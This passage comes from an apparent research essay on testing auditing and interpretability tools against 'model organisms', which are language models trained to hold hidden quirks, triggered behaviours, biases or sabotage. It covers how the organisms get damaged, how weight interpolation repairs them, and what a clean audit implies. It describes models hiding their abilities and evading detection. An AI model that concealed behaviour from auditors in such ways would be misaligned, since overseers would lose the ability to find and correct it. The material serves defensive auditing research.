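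Distilled models may be hard to read because they are trained only on their teacher's normal answers, not on artificial documents about a fictional quirk. The unusual style of those documents could affect a model's activations separately from the quirk itself. Szablewski and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

The low scores also don't show whether the tools missed information or had none to find. The activation oracles worked on prompts unrelated to the quirk. If a model represents its submarine habit only when a conversation turns to war, its activations on other subjects may contain no information about it. Component t in the 11-bit network similarly stays at 0 until the trigger arrives. A tester could check by running the oracle on military prompts and comparing its descriptions with those for a model without the quirk.

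The study used small models with harmless quirks, and its integrated training altered only one stage. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks introduced in earlier stages would be even harder to find.

### When the model organism itself is faulty

Training can damage a model while giving it the intended behaviour, and the damage can then affect the test. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria for a valid model organism:

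- It shows the behaviour when it should, and not when the relevant feature is absent.
- It keeps the knowledge and conversational ability of the model it came from.
- Its reasoning and activations look natural, without obvious marks of the special training.

They checked 11 earlier studies for five measurements that cover these criteria. All 11 measured how often the behaviour appeared. Four fully reported a test of general knowledge, one checked whether the written reasoning looked natural, and one checked whether the activations did. None fully measured conversational ability. By this count, Marks and colleagues, AuditBench and *The Model Organism Lottery* measured only the behaviour. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report some checks on three retrained models, which kept 95.4% of their original ability to follow instructions.

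Each model in one older set decides whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule, and was trained with rewards for a bare "yes" or "no". When an auditor asked one of these models to explain a decision, it gave no reasons. A tester who had measured only how well the models followed the rule would have blamed the method of questioning. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models with preference pairs, which restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens results improved most on the models that regained the most ability.

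A similar pattern appeared in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The more general knowledge a model had kept, the better the logit lens revealed its quirk, with a correlation of 0.76. A tool can therefore look worse than it is if the model is damaged, or better than it is if the activations contain unnatural marks.

The relationship between damage to the models and their scores doesn't always run in the same direction. Wang and colleagues also trained models to have biases in medical reasoning. For a bias about race, the Jacobian lens revealed more in models that had kept more medical knowledge. For a bias about gender, it revealed less in models that had kept more conversational ability. These are correlations, so the damage may not have caused the differences in scores.

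To repair a model organism, Wang and colleagues move its weights part of the way back to the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

With q = 0.8, one medical model gave biased answers about as often as before but was closer to the original model in other respects. At 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak for a useful test.

Wang and colleagues measure how natural a model's activations are by decoding the difference between the two models' activations and counting the words related to the behaviour. Fewer such words indicate a more natural model. If a benchmark accepted only models with no such words, any auditing tool that works in the same way would be certain to fail. Reporting the measurement alongside the results is safer than using it to select the models.

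### Substitutes for an exact run

No exact run is possible for these audits. The tool can't be tried on every input, because there are too many possible prompts, even short ones, and a hidden behaviour may emerge only over a long conversation. The investigator can't consider every candidate either, since there is no complete list of ways a model might misbehave. As with planted backdoors, the experimenters don't know how the network produces the behaviour, so they can't check a tool's explanation of the mechanism. If a tool keeps failing as the audits get longer, its logic may be at fault, or the audits may still not have included a conversation that brings out the behaviour.

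A tester can get closer to an exact run by narrowing the question. For example, the test might use 200 fixed prompts, half of which bring out the behaviour, and a list of 14 possible behaviours. If the tool runs on every prompt and the reader considers every listed behaviour, a wrong answer can't come from a shortage of prompts within that set or from an overlooked hypothesis. As with circuits, the tester can then restore the real limits one at a time, first by using a random 20 of the prompts, then by removing the list, and finally by having an investigator think of the prompts.

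A wrong answer with all 200 prompts could still mean that the tool is poor, that the reader misunderstands its output, or that the activations on those prompts don't contain the answer. The reader who knows the answer helps to separate the first two causes. To check the third, a tester can train a simple classifier on the activations to distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. If the classifier succeeds on unseen models made with different training methods, the activations contain the information and the tool has missed it. If it fails, the question stays open, since a better classifier might succeed.

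Naturally arising misbehaviour could be easier or harder to find than planted misbehaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and readable part of the model, so a tool may pass because of those changes. The low scores on integrated and distilled models support this concern. But Taylor and colleagues note that direct training can remove clues. A model that had developed its own reasons for hiding its abilities might write those reasons down as it worked, whereas a model trained to give bad answers has no need to reason about hiding anything. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs did sometimes state their intentions, but nobody had trained them to avoid detection.

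A tool that finds the same behaviour in integrated, distilled and ordinary model organisms is more likely to work in real audits than one that scores higher on only one kind. If a tool fails on an undamaged model, even when the prompts bring out the behaviour and the person reading its output knows the answer, that is a good reason not to rely on it for that behaviour. Failure in an open-ended audit is much weaker evidence against a tool, because the investigator may have failed to make good use of what the tool provided.

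The choice of model organism also determines how much reassurance a clean audit can give. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden behaviour, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. Text completion with generated inputs found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits on the easiest AuditBench models. If that rate applied, an audit that found nothing would lower the chance to 1.5%. At the 22.2% average for the hardest models, the chance would fall only to 8%. Nobody yet knows which figure is closer to the detection rate for misbehaviour that no one planted.
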